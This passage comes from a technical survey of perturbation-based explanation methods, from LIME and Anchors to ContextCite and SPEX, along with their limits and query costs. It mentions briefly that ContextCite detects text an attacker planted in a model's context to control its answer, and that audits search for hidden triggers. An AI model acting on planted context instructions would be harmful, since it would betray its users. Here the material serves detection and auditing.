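RISE, a 2018 method for images, covers random parts of the picture and scores each part by the model's average output over the samples in which that part is visible. It ignores the samples in which the part is hidden, so a part with no effect gets the average of all the outputs rather than zero. Applied to "not good", RISE would give "good" 0.5 and "not" 0.25. These scores make sense only relative to 0.475, the score that a word the model never used would get.

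Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, two years after LIME, gives a rule instead of a list of numbers. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the input, under which the model nearly always gives the same label even if the other features change. For a refused applicant, the rule might be "if there are two or more missed payments, the model refuses, in 97% of cases". The 97% is the rule's precision, meaning that 97% of the altered inputs that meet the conditions keep the original label. The user sets a minimum precision, typically 95%. Among the rules that reach it, the method looks for one with high coverage, which is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

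The search starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time. It keeps the most promising candidates and queries the model on more samples until there is enough evidence that a rule reaches the required precision. Craven's toy network shows the benefit. It outputs "yes" when feature 1 is present along with at least two of "feature 2 present", "feature 3 present" and "feature 5 absent". For an input with features 1, 2 and 3 present, RULENEG returned the faulty rule "feature 1 present". If the other features are on or off with equal probability, that rule's precision is only 50%, so Anchors would reject it. Adding feature 2 raises the precision to 75%, and adding feature 3 raises it to 100%. The finished rule covers one input in eight.

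Covert and colleagues do not include Anchors among their 26 methods, but the same three choices describe it. It replaces features with random values, records whether the label stays the same, and summarises the results as a set of features. These features form a rule that, unlike a coefficient, includes the conditions under which it applies. The rule's precision still depends on how the method generates the altered inputs, and its conditions are enough for a refusal but do not show what changes would lead to an approval. Close to the boundary between two labels, a rule may need so many conditions that it covers hardly any other input.

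### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such explanations at work. Of these, 22 usually ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. For most of them, a disagreement meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. They did not mind that the numbers differed, since they knew the methods use different scales.

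Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. Random noise explains little of this disagreement, because they used large numbers of samples.

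On news articles, they compared the 11 highest-scoring words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same position in both lists. This test is demanding because swapping two neighbouring words counts as two failures. Across all words, the rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and about 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

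On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and the same top patches 95% of the time. The patches came from hand-drawn outlines of objects, which usually divide a picture into only a few regions. With so few features, two regressions that differ mainly in their kernels tend to give similar results. The correlation between integrated gradients and another gradient method, which both score single pixels, was 0.001.

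Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either described a rule of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they had no approach.

### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) trace disagreements between explanation methods to the inputs on which each method fits its surrogate. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all amount to fitting a linear model to the black-box model. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use, how they weight them, and whether they match the black-box model's outputs or its gradients.

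Different methods can give very different correct answers for the same model and input. For f = 2x at x = 0.3, the gradient is 2, occlusion with zero as the replacement value gives 0.6, the Shapley value is −0.4, and LIME with four bins gives −0.33. The model is a straight line, so its shape cannot cause the disagreement. The answers differ because the gradient compares 0.3 with a slightly larger value, occlusion compares it with zero, the Shapley value with the average, and LIME with the other three bins.

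Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for models that are not linear. However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error of the best possible surrogate over the whole input space. In effect, no straight line fits a curve everywhere. The result is weaker than it may seem, because the other neighbourhood may be far from the input the user cares about. It does mean that asking for the best explanation makes sense only once the user has chosen a neighbourhood.

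Benchmarks for explanations also favour methods that change the input in the same way the benchmark does. Han and colleagues took a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, integrated gradients and the methods that switch features off did best. When they added a little noise instead, the plain gradient and its smoothed version did best.

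Han and colleagues suggest checking, before choosing a neighbourhood, that the explanation returns the black-box model's coefficients when that model is linear. With continuous features, gradients pass this check, and so does a version of LIME that adds small random noise. Standard LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fail because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Switching a feature fully off can also miss its effect. For f = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so these three methods give x a score of zero at x = 1, even though a small change in x there changes the output.

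### An impossibility theorem

Many users want to learn from an explanation what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether a somewhat higher income would help a particular applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the model's average output over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear, in the theorem's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's function when the model is a sum of one function per feature, with no interactions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

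There are also conditions on the data and the model. The feature must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, which excludes on/off features such as the presence of a word. Some of the baseline must lie outside the small range that the question is about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

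A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Suppose two banks' models both give the applicant a repayment probability of 0.6 at her income of 38,000. Near that income, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. At incomes far from 38,000, each model can take whatever values bring its average output to 0.5. By completeness, income then gets the same score in both models, 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, so nobody can tell from the score whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

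In general, suppose a reader uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. The reader's success rates on the hardest rising model and the hardest falling model add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect.

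The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not show how often the scores mislead. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

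The theorem shows that a reader can infer little about small changes from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP's do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

LIME does not meet the theorem's conditions because it is not complete. In the narrower fit to "not good", for instance, its coefficients add up to −0.82, but the output for the review is only 0.4 lower than for the empty text. In the experiments, LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, though not on images. But Bilodeau and colleagues used a simplified version that draws 100 samples close to the input and has no bins or switches, so this success does not carry over to the public package.

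Although the theorem does not cover LIME, the same kind of counterexample applies to the LIME package with its default settings for tables. Its coefficients depend only on the average output within each combination of bins, so two models with the same averages get the same coefficients, even if one model's output rises with income around 38,000 and the other's falls.

### Asking the model directly

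Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. To find out whether a higher income would help, the bank can enter the application again with higher incomes. For a single feature, they give a formula for the chance that n random queries reveal an effect. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, five queries within a range of 5% have a 92% chance of revealing an effect of at least 1%. For ten features that may act together, the number of queries rises to roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially as more features are added. The calculation requires a limit on how fast the output can change, and someone who can only query the model has to assume that limit.

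Assumptions of this kind may be unavoidable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how informative an explanation is by how much it narrows down the functions the model could be, beyond what the prediction already reveals. By this measure, common explanations are uninformative unless the user can make a strong assumption about the model, such as that it is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

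Amoukou and Brunel extend their criticism of LIME to Shapley values. In their model with two formulas, where feature 6 decides which one applies, feature 3 gets a score even for an input whose formula doesn't use it. This is because feature 3 is added before feature 6 in half of the orders, while the method is still averaging over both formulas. If the two formulas apply equally often, feature 3 gets a quarter of the score it would have if its own formula always applied. This happens even when the Shapley values are computed exactly and the features are independent.

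Whether this is an error depends on the comparison the user has in mind. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Compared with (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, since only x₂ has changed. Amoukou and Brunel want to explain the formula that produced their model's output, while a Shapley value explains how that output differs from the average over other inputs, some of which the model handles with the other formula.

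Another proposal is to score groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that group scores can succeed in those cases. In "not good", the pair of words gets a score of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the interaction doesn't have to be split between "not" and "good".

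## Perturbation-based explanation of language models

A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose a loan officer gives such a model a long credit file and gets back a one-sentence summary. She can delete parts of the file to find out which ones led to the summary, but standard LIME doesn't fit the task. Its surrogate predicts a number, whereas the summary is text. A list of coefficients for several thousand words would also be unreadable. Cost is another problem. With a file of 10,000 tokens, the package's default of 5,000 samples comes to 50 million input tokens, which would cost $125 for a single explanation at the GPT-4o price that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list in *Revitalizing Black-Box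 Interpretability*.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the provider reveals token probabilities, the officer can keep the original summary and calculate how probable it still is after each deletion. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny: 50 tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.005. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, therefore average the logarithms:

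score(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. A deletion can make the original answer very unlikely, so a service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens is not enough to compute the score.

Many services return only text, so the officer has to run the model on each altered input and compare the new answer with the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this by asking a model where Beyoncé was born, given a short biography. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". If a deletion leaves the answer unchanged, the score is 1, and if the answer becomes "Not in the context", the score is 0.01. Deleting "and raised" from the biography changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4 although it answers the question just as well.

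Comparing the two answers requires a second model. It can turn both answers into embeddings, which are then compared by the angle between them. BERTScore matches the answers token by token, and other measures estimate whether one answer implies the other. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the resulting explanations for news summaries. The two similarity measures based on embeddings ranked the parts of an article in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between the probability score and the text-only scores was 0.43 to 0.58. The choice of score therefore changes the explanation, even with the same model, article and summary.

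gSMILE, from *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025), measures how far the answer moves. It makes small edits to the prompt and compares texts by Word Mover's Distance, the least total distance that the words of one text must travel, in embedding space, to become the words of the other. It weights each altered prompt by its closeness to the original, fits a linear surrogate to the shifts in the output, and displays the coefficients as a heatmap over the prompt. Dehghani and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, and report the highest fidelity for Claude 2.1 and the highest consistency for GPT-3.5. Word Mover's Distance treats a text as a bag of words, however. "The drug is safe, not dangerous" and "The drug is dangerous, not safe" are at distance zero, so a prompt word that reversed the advice in this way would appear to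 have no effect.

### C-LIME: few deletions and finer units

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, splits the input into units, scores them, and splits only the most important ones further. It works with several scoring methods. C-LIME is the closest of these to LIME, but it limits how many samples it draws and how much it deletes.

For a news summary, the procedure has these steps:

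1. A parser divides the article into sentences. The user excludes parts that need no score, such as punctuation and the instructions to the model.
2. C-LIME deletes up to three sentences at a time and scores the model's output for each altered article. It draws about ten samples per sentence.
3. It fits a weighted sum by least squares, with one coefficient per sentence.
4. MExGen rescales the coefficients so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is +1. It selects at most three sentences, all of which must score at least 1/3.
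5. The parser splits the selected sentences into phrases of up to ten words. The other sentences stay whole, and C-LIME repeats the scoring on the mixture.

At ten queries per unit, the first round takes 200 queries for an article of 20 sentences with ten phrases each. If MExGen then splits three sentences into phrases, the second round covers 17 sentences and 30 phrases and takes 470 queries. Scoring all 200 phrases directly would take 2,000.

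C-LIME also weights samples differently from LIME, giving the same total weight to each number of deletions. With 20 sentences there are 20 ways to delete one and 190 ways to delete two, so a sample with one deletion counts 9.5 times as much as a sample with two. All samples stay close to the original article, unlike those of the LIME package. The drawback is that if four sentences state the same fact, all four may get coefficients near zero, because deleting three of them still leaves the fact in the text.

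To test the explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked units first, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the score fell. The table gives the area under the curve of this drop, where higher is better. The rows use different scores, so only figures within a row are comparable. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages. The tests used 500 or 1,000 examples per model and dataset. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to the same units that C-LIME uses. PartitionSHAP is a Shapley method that groups neighbouring tokens, and it had at least as many queries as C-LIME.

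| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

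C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, but it barely beat leave-one-out, which needs only one query per unit. The margin over leave-one-out was small partly because MExGen always used leave-one-out to choose the sentences for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, to save queries, and used C-LIME only for the phrases or words. Most of the advantage over PartitionSHAP seems to come from the choice of units and the refinement, both of which leave-one-out shares.

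In a comparison on DistilBART, C-LIME also clearly beat ordinary LIME with the same units and at least as many queries. But the test favours C-LIME, because both the method and the test delete a few units from an otherwise intact article. The benchmarks that Han and colleagues studied had a similar bias.

One shortcut is to ask the language model which parts of the article it relied on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models rank the numbered units of an article by their importance to the summary. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, the model's own ranking scored 9.5 and C-LIME's 18.9, using token probabilities. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, whose own ranking scored 10.5 against C-LIME's 12.7 on XSUM and 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/DM. Although a model's ranking is only more generated output, the larger model's ranking predicted the effect of deleting text from news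 articles fairly well.

### ContextCite: 32 queries for 98 sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding which sentences in the context, the documents that accompany a question, led a model to a statement. An ordinary citation points to text that supports a statement. ContextCite is meant to find the text that caused the statement, even if the model misread that text and wrote something false that no sentence supports.

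ContextCite deletes a random selection of sentences, each with probability one half, and computes the probability p that the model would still give its original response. It converts this into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a weighted sum can. It then fits

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not. The fit uses the lasso, so most coefficients are exactly zero.

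In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 queries. That is too few for ordinary least squares, but the lasso can succeed if only a few sentences matter. Here only two sentences matter, and deleting both lowers the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects. The 32 outputs fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting those two sentences.

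Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether such cases are typical. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. On news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was usually small, even in long contexts. Because this check deletes one sentence at a time, it misses facts that the context repeats. ContextCite's own samples handle repetition somewhat better because they omit half of the context on average. A quarter of the samples omit both copies of a fact that appears twice, but only one in 32 omits every copy of a fact that appears five times.

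Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. They compared it with leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. They measured how far the response's log-probability falls when the highest-scoring sentences are removed, and how well the coefficients rank the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. They found ContextCite effective on both measures. It also helped models verify their own statements, and it consistently identified text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the answer. Answers improved when the model tried again with only the most relevant sentences. These uses depend only on correctly predicting the effects of deletion, not on how the model reaches its answer.

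### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

Like LIME, ContextCite and C-LIME model the output as a sum of separate effects, one for each part of the input, so they miss interactions between parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words show that "never" and "fails" both count towards a positive review, but not that they do so only as a pair. Testing every combination is not feasible, because 100 words have about 79 million groups of up to five.

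SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

S is the set of inputs that are present, T runs over all groups, and F(T) is the coefficient of group T. The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's members is present. "Not good" from the earlier sections has four terms:

| Group | F |
|---|---|
| No words | 0.475 |
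| "good" | −0.025 |
| "not" | 0.225 |
| "good" and "not" | −0.175 |

For the full review, the signs are +, −, − and +, which gives 0.475 + 0.025 − 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.1, the model's output. Before the signs are applied, the single-word terms are −0.025 and 0.225, and multiplying them by −2 gives LIME's coefficients with equal weights, +0.05 and −0.45. LIME leaves out the pair's term, which accounts for 37% of the variation in the outputs, so its R² was 0.63.

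With n inputs there are 2ⁿ terms, but SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It chooses its deletions so that the terms fall into 256 bins whose sums it can measure. If a bin contains only one large term, the sum gives that term's value, but not the group of inputs it belongs to. To find the group, SPEX repeats the queries with a fixed pattern of inputs flipped, so that deleted inputs are restored and kept ones are deleted. The term changes sign if the pattern includes an odd number of the group's members. After enough patterns, the list of sign changes identifies the group. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the group if a few signs are wrong. SPEX uses three different sets of bins, so terms that share a bin in one set can fall into different bins in another.

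The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs require only 50% more queries than 100. But even 100 inputs require about 20,000 queries, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two sets of reading questions with Llama-3.2-3B. On long inputs, its surrogate reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than LIME, SHAP and other single-feature methods. In one example from *HotpotQA*, the answer lay in three of 128 sentences, and those three formed the strongest three-way interaction. People had marked the sentences needed for each *HotpotQA* answer, and SPEX recovered them better than other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these markings are a flat list, so they can show whether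 SPEX found the right sentences but not whether it found the right relation between them.

Kang and colleagues also studied a trick question. A trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, and the model must say whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, the researchers found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer as a group. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the well-known puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people. The interaction is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Telling the same story with a different vehicle and switch would test it directly.

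ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same fidelity. It relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in language models. When a large group of inputs matters, most of the groups formed by leaving out one member also matter (more than 80% in their samples). Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random deletions, fits a series of small trees to the outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and calculates the terms from the trees. About 200 terms match the fidelity of the full set.

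The experiments used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n × log₂ n queries, where n is the length of the input. The last column gives the range at the highest setting.

| Dataset | Inputs | Model | Queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT | 16,400 to 36,900 |
| HotpotQA | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | 3,100 to 7,200 |
| DROP (reading questions) | 256 to 512 words | Llama-3-8B | 16,400 to 36,900 |
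| MS-COCO (captioned images) | 60 to 85 patches and words | CLIP | 2,800 to 4,400 |

ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso, the kind of surrogate ContextCite uses. As queries increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. With this many queries, SPEX itself found more influential inputs than the lasso only on the movie reviews.

Fidelity here means R² on random deletions that remove half of the input on average, or about 150 words of a 300-word review. A surrogate can score well on such fragments by capturing interactions that have no role in the intact review. The terms are also hard to read, as the papers on both methods acknowledge. The sign of a pair's term depends on whether exactly one of the two words is present, which is an unnatural way to describe the effect of "never fails". The terms convert exactly into Shapley values or "both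 present" effects, but that still leaves hundreds of interactions to read.

Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to answer the question "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the question of how the model computes with them to research on its internals. They also applied the same algorithm to about 96 attention heads at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, switching heads off instead of deleting words. Attention heads are internal parts of the model that pass information between tokens, so the explanation is then no longer pedagogical.

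### Using one model to explain another

Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions with 1,000 samples each takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. Language models often respond alike to similar inputs, so Liu and colleagues reduce this cost by generating the explanation from a small, cheap model and applying it to the expensive one.

They first test whether the small model is suitable for the task. On up to 50 inputs for which both models give the same answer, they calculate

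d = fidelity of the small model's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanation

Both fidelities measure how often the surrogate predicts GPT-4o's answer to altered inputs. The small model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies above zero. After that, each new input goes to both models. If they give the same answer, the small model supplies the explanation. Otherwise, the user pays for an explanation from GPT-4o.

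The experiments tested LIME and KernelSHAP with 12 models on 2,210 sentences for sentiment analysis, 1,321 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 200 questions with short written answers. Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, which matches their results for a small model that runs on the user's own computer at no charge. With the best paid small model, LIME explanations cost about a tenth of the full price for sentiment and a fifth for multiple choice, where the models disagree more often.

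For the multiple-choice questions, the next table shows how often LIME surrogates predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. The first two columns use surrogates fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

| High-school subject | Qwen's explanation, all questions | Qwen's explanation, same answer only | GPT-4o's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 58.6% | 73.4% | 80.4% |
| Computer science | 76.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
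| Microeconomics | 78.9% | 83.0% | 89.7% |
| Psychology | 79.8% | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| World history | 82.7% | 85.2% | 96.8% |

The "over 90% fidelity" that Liu and colleagues report is relative to GPT-4o's own explanation. In chemistry, for example, 73.4% is about 91% of 80.4%. The comparison is also uneven, because the middle column excludes questions on which the models disagree and the last column includes them. Without that filter, the chemistry explanations transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the questions involve calculation, where small differences in ability lead to different answers.

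More seriously, this measure hardly tests the coefficients. If GPT-4o gives the same answer to 85% of the altered versions of a question, a surrogate with every coefficient at zero can score 85%, much like Diederich's tree for business news. A surrogate could therefore pass the test even if its answers depend on different words than GPT-4o's do, and its coefficients would then mislead a user about which words affect GPT-4o's answers.

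Liu and colleagues' practical tests are better evidence because they measure the effect on GPT-4o itself. Users often put worked examples in a prompt, and each one adds to the cost. Liu and colleagues used the small model's KernelSHAP scores to remove the least important examples for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. In chemistry, this removed 41.0% of the examples, compared with 49.2% using GPT-4o's own scores and 29.0% when removing examples at random. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment fell below 80%. Removing the examples with negative scores raised accuracy to 94.0% with the small model's scores and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own.

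These results show that examples useful to one model tend to be useful to the others. This agreement is least surprising for misleading examples, which would harm almost any competent model. But an audit usually looks for a bias or a hidden trigger that one model has and others lack. The small model's explanation can't reveal it, and an average over 50 inputs will probably miss it if it is rare. The small model's explanation is best treated as a list of guesses about the expensive model. The user can check the top few by deleting those parts of the input and querying the expensive model, which takes a few queries instead of 1,000.

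### Long chains of steps

The outputs in these experiments were short. Liu and colleagues took multiple-choice answers from the first token and capped written answers at 20 tokens, and the larger models in the MExGen tests wrote one-sentence summaries. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before its answer, and an agent alternates between writing and acting, for instance by running a program and reading the result. Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to match less well on tasks that need heavy reasoning, which would send more inputs back to the large model. Long chains of steps also complicate every removal method, because deleting a sentence can affect the answer indirectly by changing the intermediate steps.

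ContextCite can explain a single statement in a response by keeping the response up to that point fixed. Suppose a prompt gives a price of $40 and a discount of 25%, and the model writes "The discount is $10", then "The new price is $30", and finally answers "$30". With the discount deleted from the prompt but the two steps kept, the model can still copy "$30" from the line above. The discount then gets a score near zero even though the answer depends on it, because the score measures only the prompt's direct effect on the last line. If the model instead writes the whole response again without the discount, the answer changes and the score is large, because the score now includes the discount's effect through the steps.

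The steps in a chain of thought can also serve as the units to perturb. Deleting "The discount is $10" has no effect on the answer if "The new price is $30" stays. This shows only that the step is unnecessary once its result appears later, not that the model could have reached $30 without it. Deleting a step can also leave a gap that the model would not have left in its own writing, so the effect on the answer may reflect the gap more than the missing content.

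Rewriting the response captures the full effect but adds noise, because models often choose tokens at random. Suppose an agent completes a task in 70% of runs with a certain document and in 60% without it. Measuring that difference to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 170 runs with the document and 170 without it. These runs test only one unit, and each may involve hundreds of model calls.

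LIME needs the same list of units in every sample, with each unit either kept or removed, but removing a unit from an agent's input can change which later units exist. An agent that never receives an early instruction may open a different file, and everything it reads afterwards will differ. The third search result of the original run may not exist in the new one, so it can't have a coefficient. A user can avoid this by keeping the log of the original run, deleting entries from it, and measuring the probability of the agent's next action. The units are then well defined, but the scores only explain that one action given the rest of the log, not how earlier actions produced the log.

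## What can be explained with query access alone

LIME can explain a loan model, an image classifier or a chatbot because it uses only the model's output f(z) for each altered input z. The rest of the calculation is the same whether the outputs come from a neural network, a random forest or a person following written rules.

A bank can therefore compare models of different types, such as a random forest and the neural network that might replace it. It sends both models the same 5,000 invented applicants and fits the same kind of surrogate to each set of outputs. Suppose "income between 31,000 and 45,000" gets a coefficient of −0.08 for the forest and −0.02 for the network. LIME's coefficients add up across models, so the difference of −0.06 is also the coefficient LIME would produce for the forest's output minus the network's. This works only if both surrogates keep all the features, since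 surrogates limited to ten features each may not keep the same ones. The models' outputs must also be on the same scale. If one model returns a credit score from 300 to 850, the bank has to convert it into a probability first, and the conversion affects the coefficients.

If the bank adopts the network, it can keep its explanation software and the format its staff know. But the old explanations describe the forest, so explaining the network's score for an applicant requires new queries and new coefficients.

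Edwards and Veale (2017) point out in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that when a firm offers its model through an API, which lets other programs send queries, outsiders might use the method to build explanations without the firm's approval.

### What the user still needs

The user has to be able to choose the inputs. A bank that buys a model can usually enter any applicant data it likes, but an applicant applies once and gets one answer. Much of the input may come from a credit file that she can't edit. Some websites let people try out a credit score by filling in a questionnaire, which gives them a little query access around their own data. Finding out how a system treats other people is harder, because an invented person needs a convincing history. Edwards and Veale cite a former director of operations at MI6, the British intelligence service, who thought that even spies would soon be unable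 to adopt plausible false identities.

The user must also know what the inputs are. Anyone can see the words in a review, but LinkedIn has claimed to hold over 100,000 variables on each of its users. Edwards and Veale note that such variables can include the time someone takes to click, or text typed into a box and deleted before posting. If the person querying a model never thinks to vary such a variable, the queries won't reveal that the model uses it.

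LIME works much better with a numeric score than with only a decision. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant with high debts and a new job a repayment probability of 0.40, and the bank requires 0.7. Low debts would add 0.15 and a long time in the job would add 0.10, so both together would only bring the probability to 0.65. If the service returns only "approve" or "refuse", all 5,000 of LIME's perturbed samples come back "refuse" and every coefficient is zero. If it returns probabilities, LIME gives coefficients of −0.15 for "high debts" and −0.10 for "new job". The zeros are correct in that neither change, nor both together, would have got the applicant the loan, but they don't show how each change affects the score.

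The number of queries matters more to outsiders than to the model's owner. At one query per second, LIME's default of 5,000 samples takes 83 minutes per explanation. A lender that refuses 200 people a day would need a million queries a day to explain every refusal.

All the queries also have to reach the same version of the model. If the supplier replaces it halfway through, the surrogate approximates the average of the two versions. A feature with a coefficient of +0.2 in the old version and −0.2 in the new one comes out near zero, although both versions depend on it. To catch this, the user can resend the original application every few hundred queries and check whether its score changes. This check can miss a replacement, because two versions can agree on one applicant and differ on others.

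Even when an API accepts thousands of queries, its terms may not allow them, and suppliers have reasons to set limits. One reason is that people might learn to game the system. Edwards and Veale consider this fear exaggerated, and add that a system that works only while its logic stays secret is probably too fragile for important decisions. Another reason is that someone with enough money can reconstruct a hosted model from its answers, as researchers have shown.

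### Trade secrets and unusual people

Edwards and Veale wrote about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a year before it took effect. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, protects trade secrets. The EU's earlier data protection law contained a similar defence, which Edwards and Veale thought probably explained why people had made so little use of the same right since 1995.

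They saw pedagogical explanations as a way to explain a model while letting the firm keep its structure secret. A decompositional explanation needs most of that structure, but a pedagogical system can learn what it needs by querying the model "like an oracle", so the firm doesn't have to disclose any weights or code. They also argued that a rival could not easily rebuild the model from such explanations, since each one covers only people similar to the person who asked.

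This last argument holds for the explanation but not for the query access needed to produce it. An applicant who receives ten coefficients learns very little about the rest of the model, but someone who can send 5,000 queries of their own choosing for each of many applicants is well placed to copy it. A firm that wants to protect its model would therefore run LIME itself and share only the result, and the applicant would have to trust the firm's choice of bins, kernel and samples.

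Edwards and Veale also worried that explanations from simplified models may fail the people most likely to want them. People who feel that a system has misjudged them are more likely than average to be unusual in the data, and a simplified model captures the main pattern but drops the outliers, as a trend line does on a scatterplot. Edwards and Veale described this as an open question and noted the lack of empirical research.

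The worry applies most directly to a single surrogate for everyone, such as a TREPAN tree. LIME fits a new surrogate for each person, which should help, but its default settings for tabular data undo much of the benefit. The top income bin has no upper limit, so an applicant who earns 2 million gets the same explanation as someone just inside the top quarter who matches her other bins and categories. The default kernel is only weakly local, so the fit also depends heavily on how the model treats more ordinary applicants.

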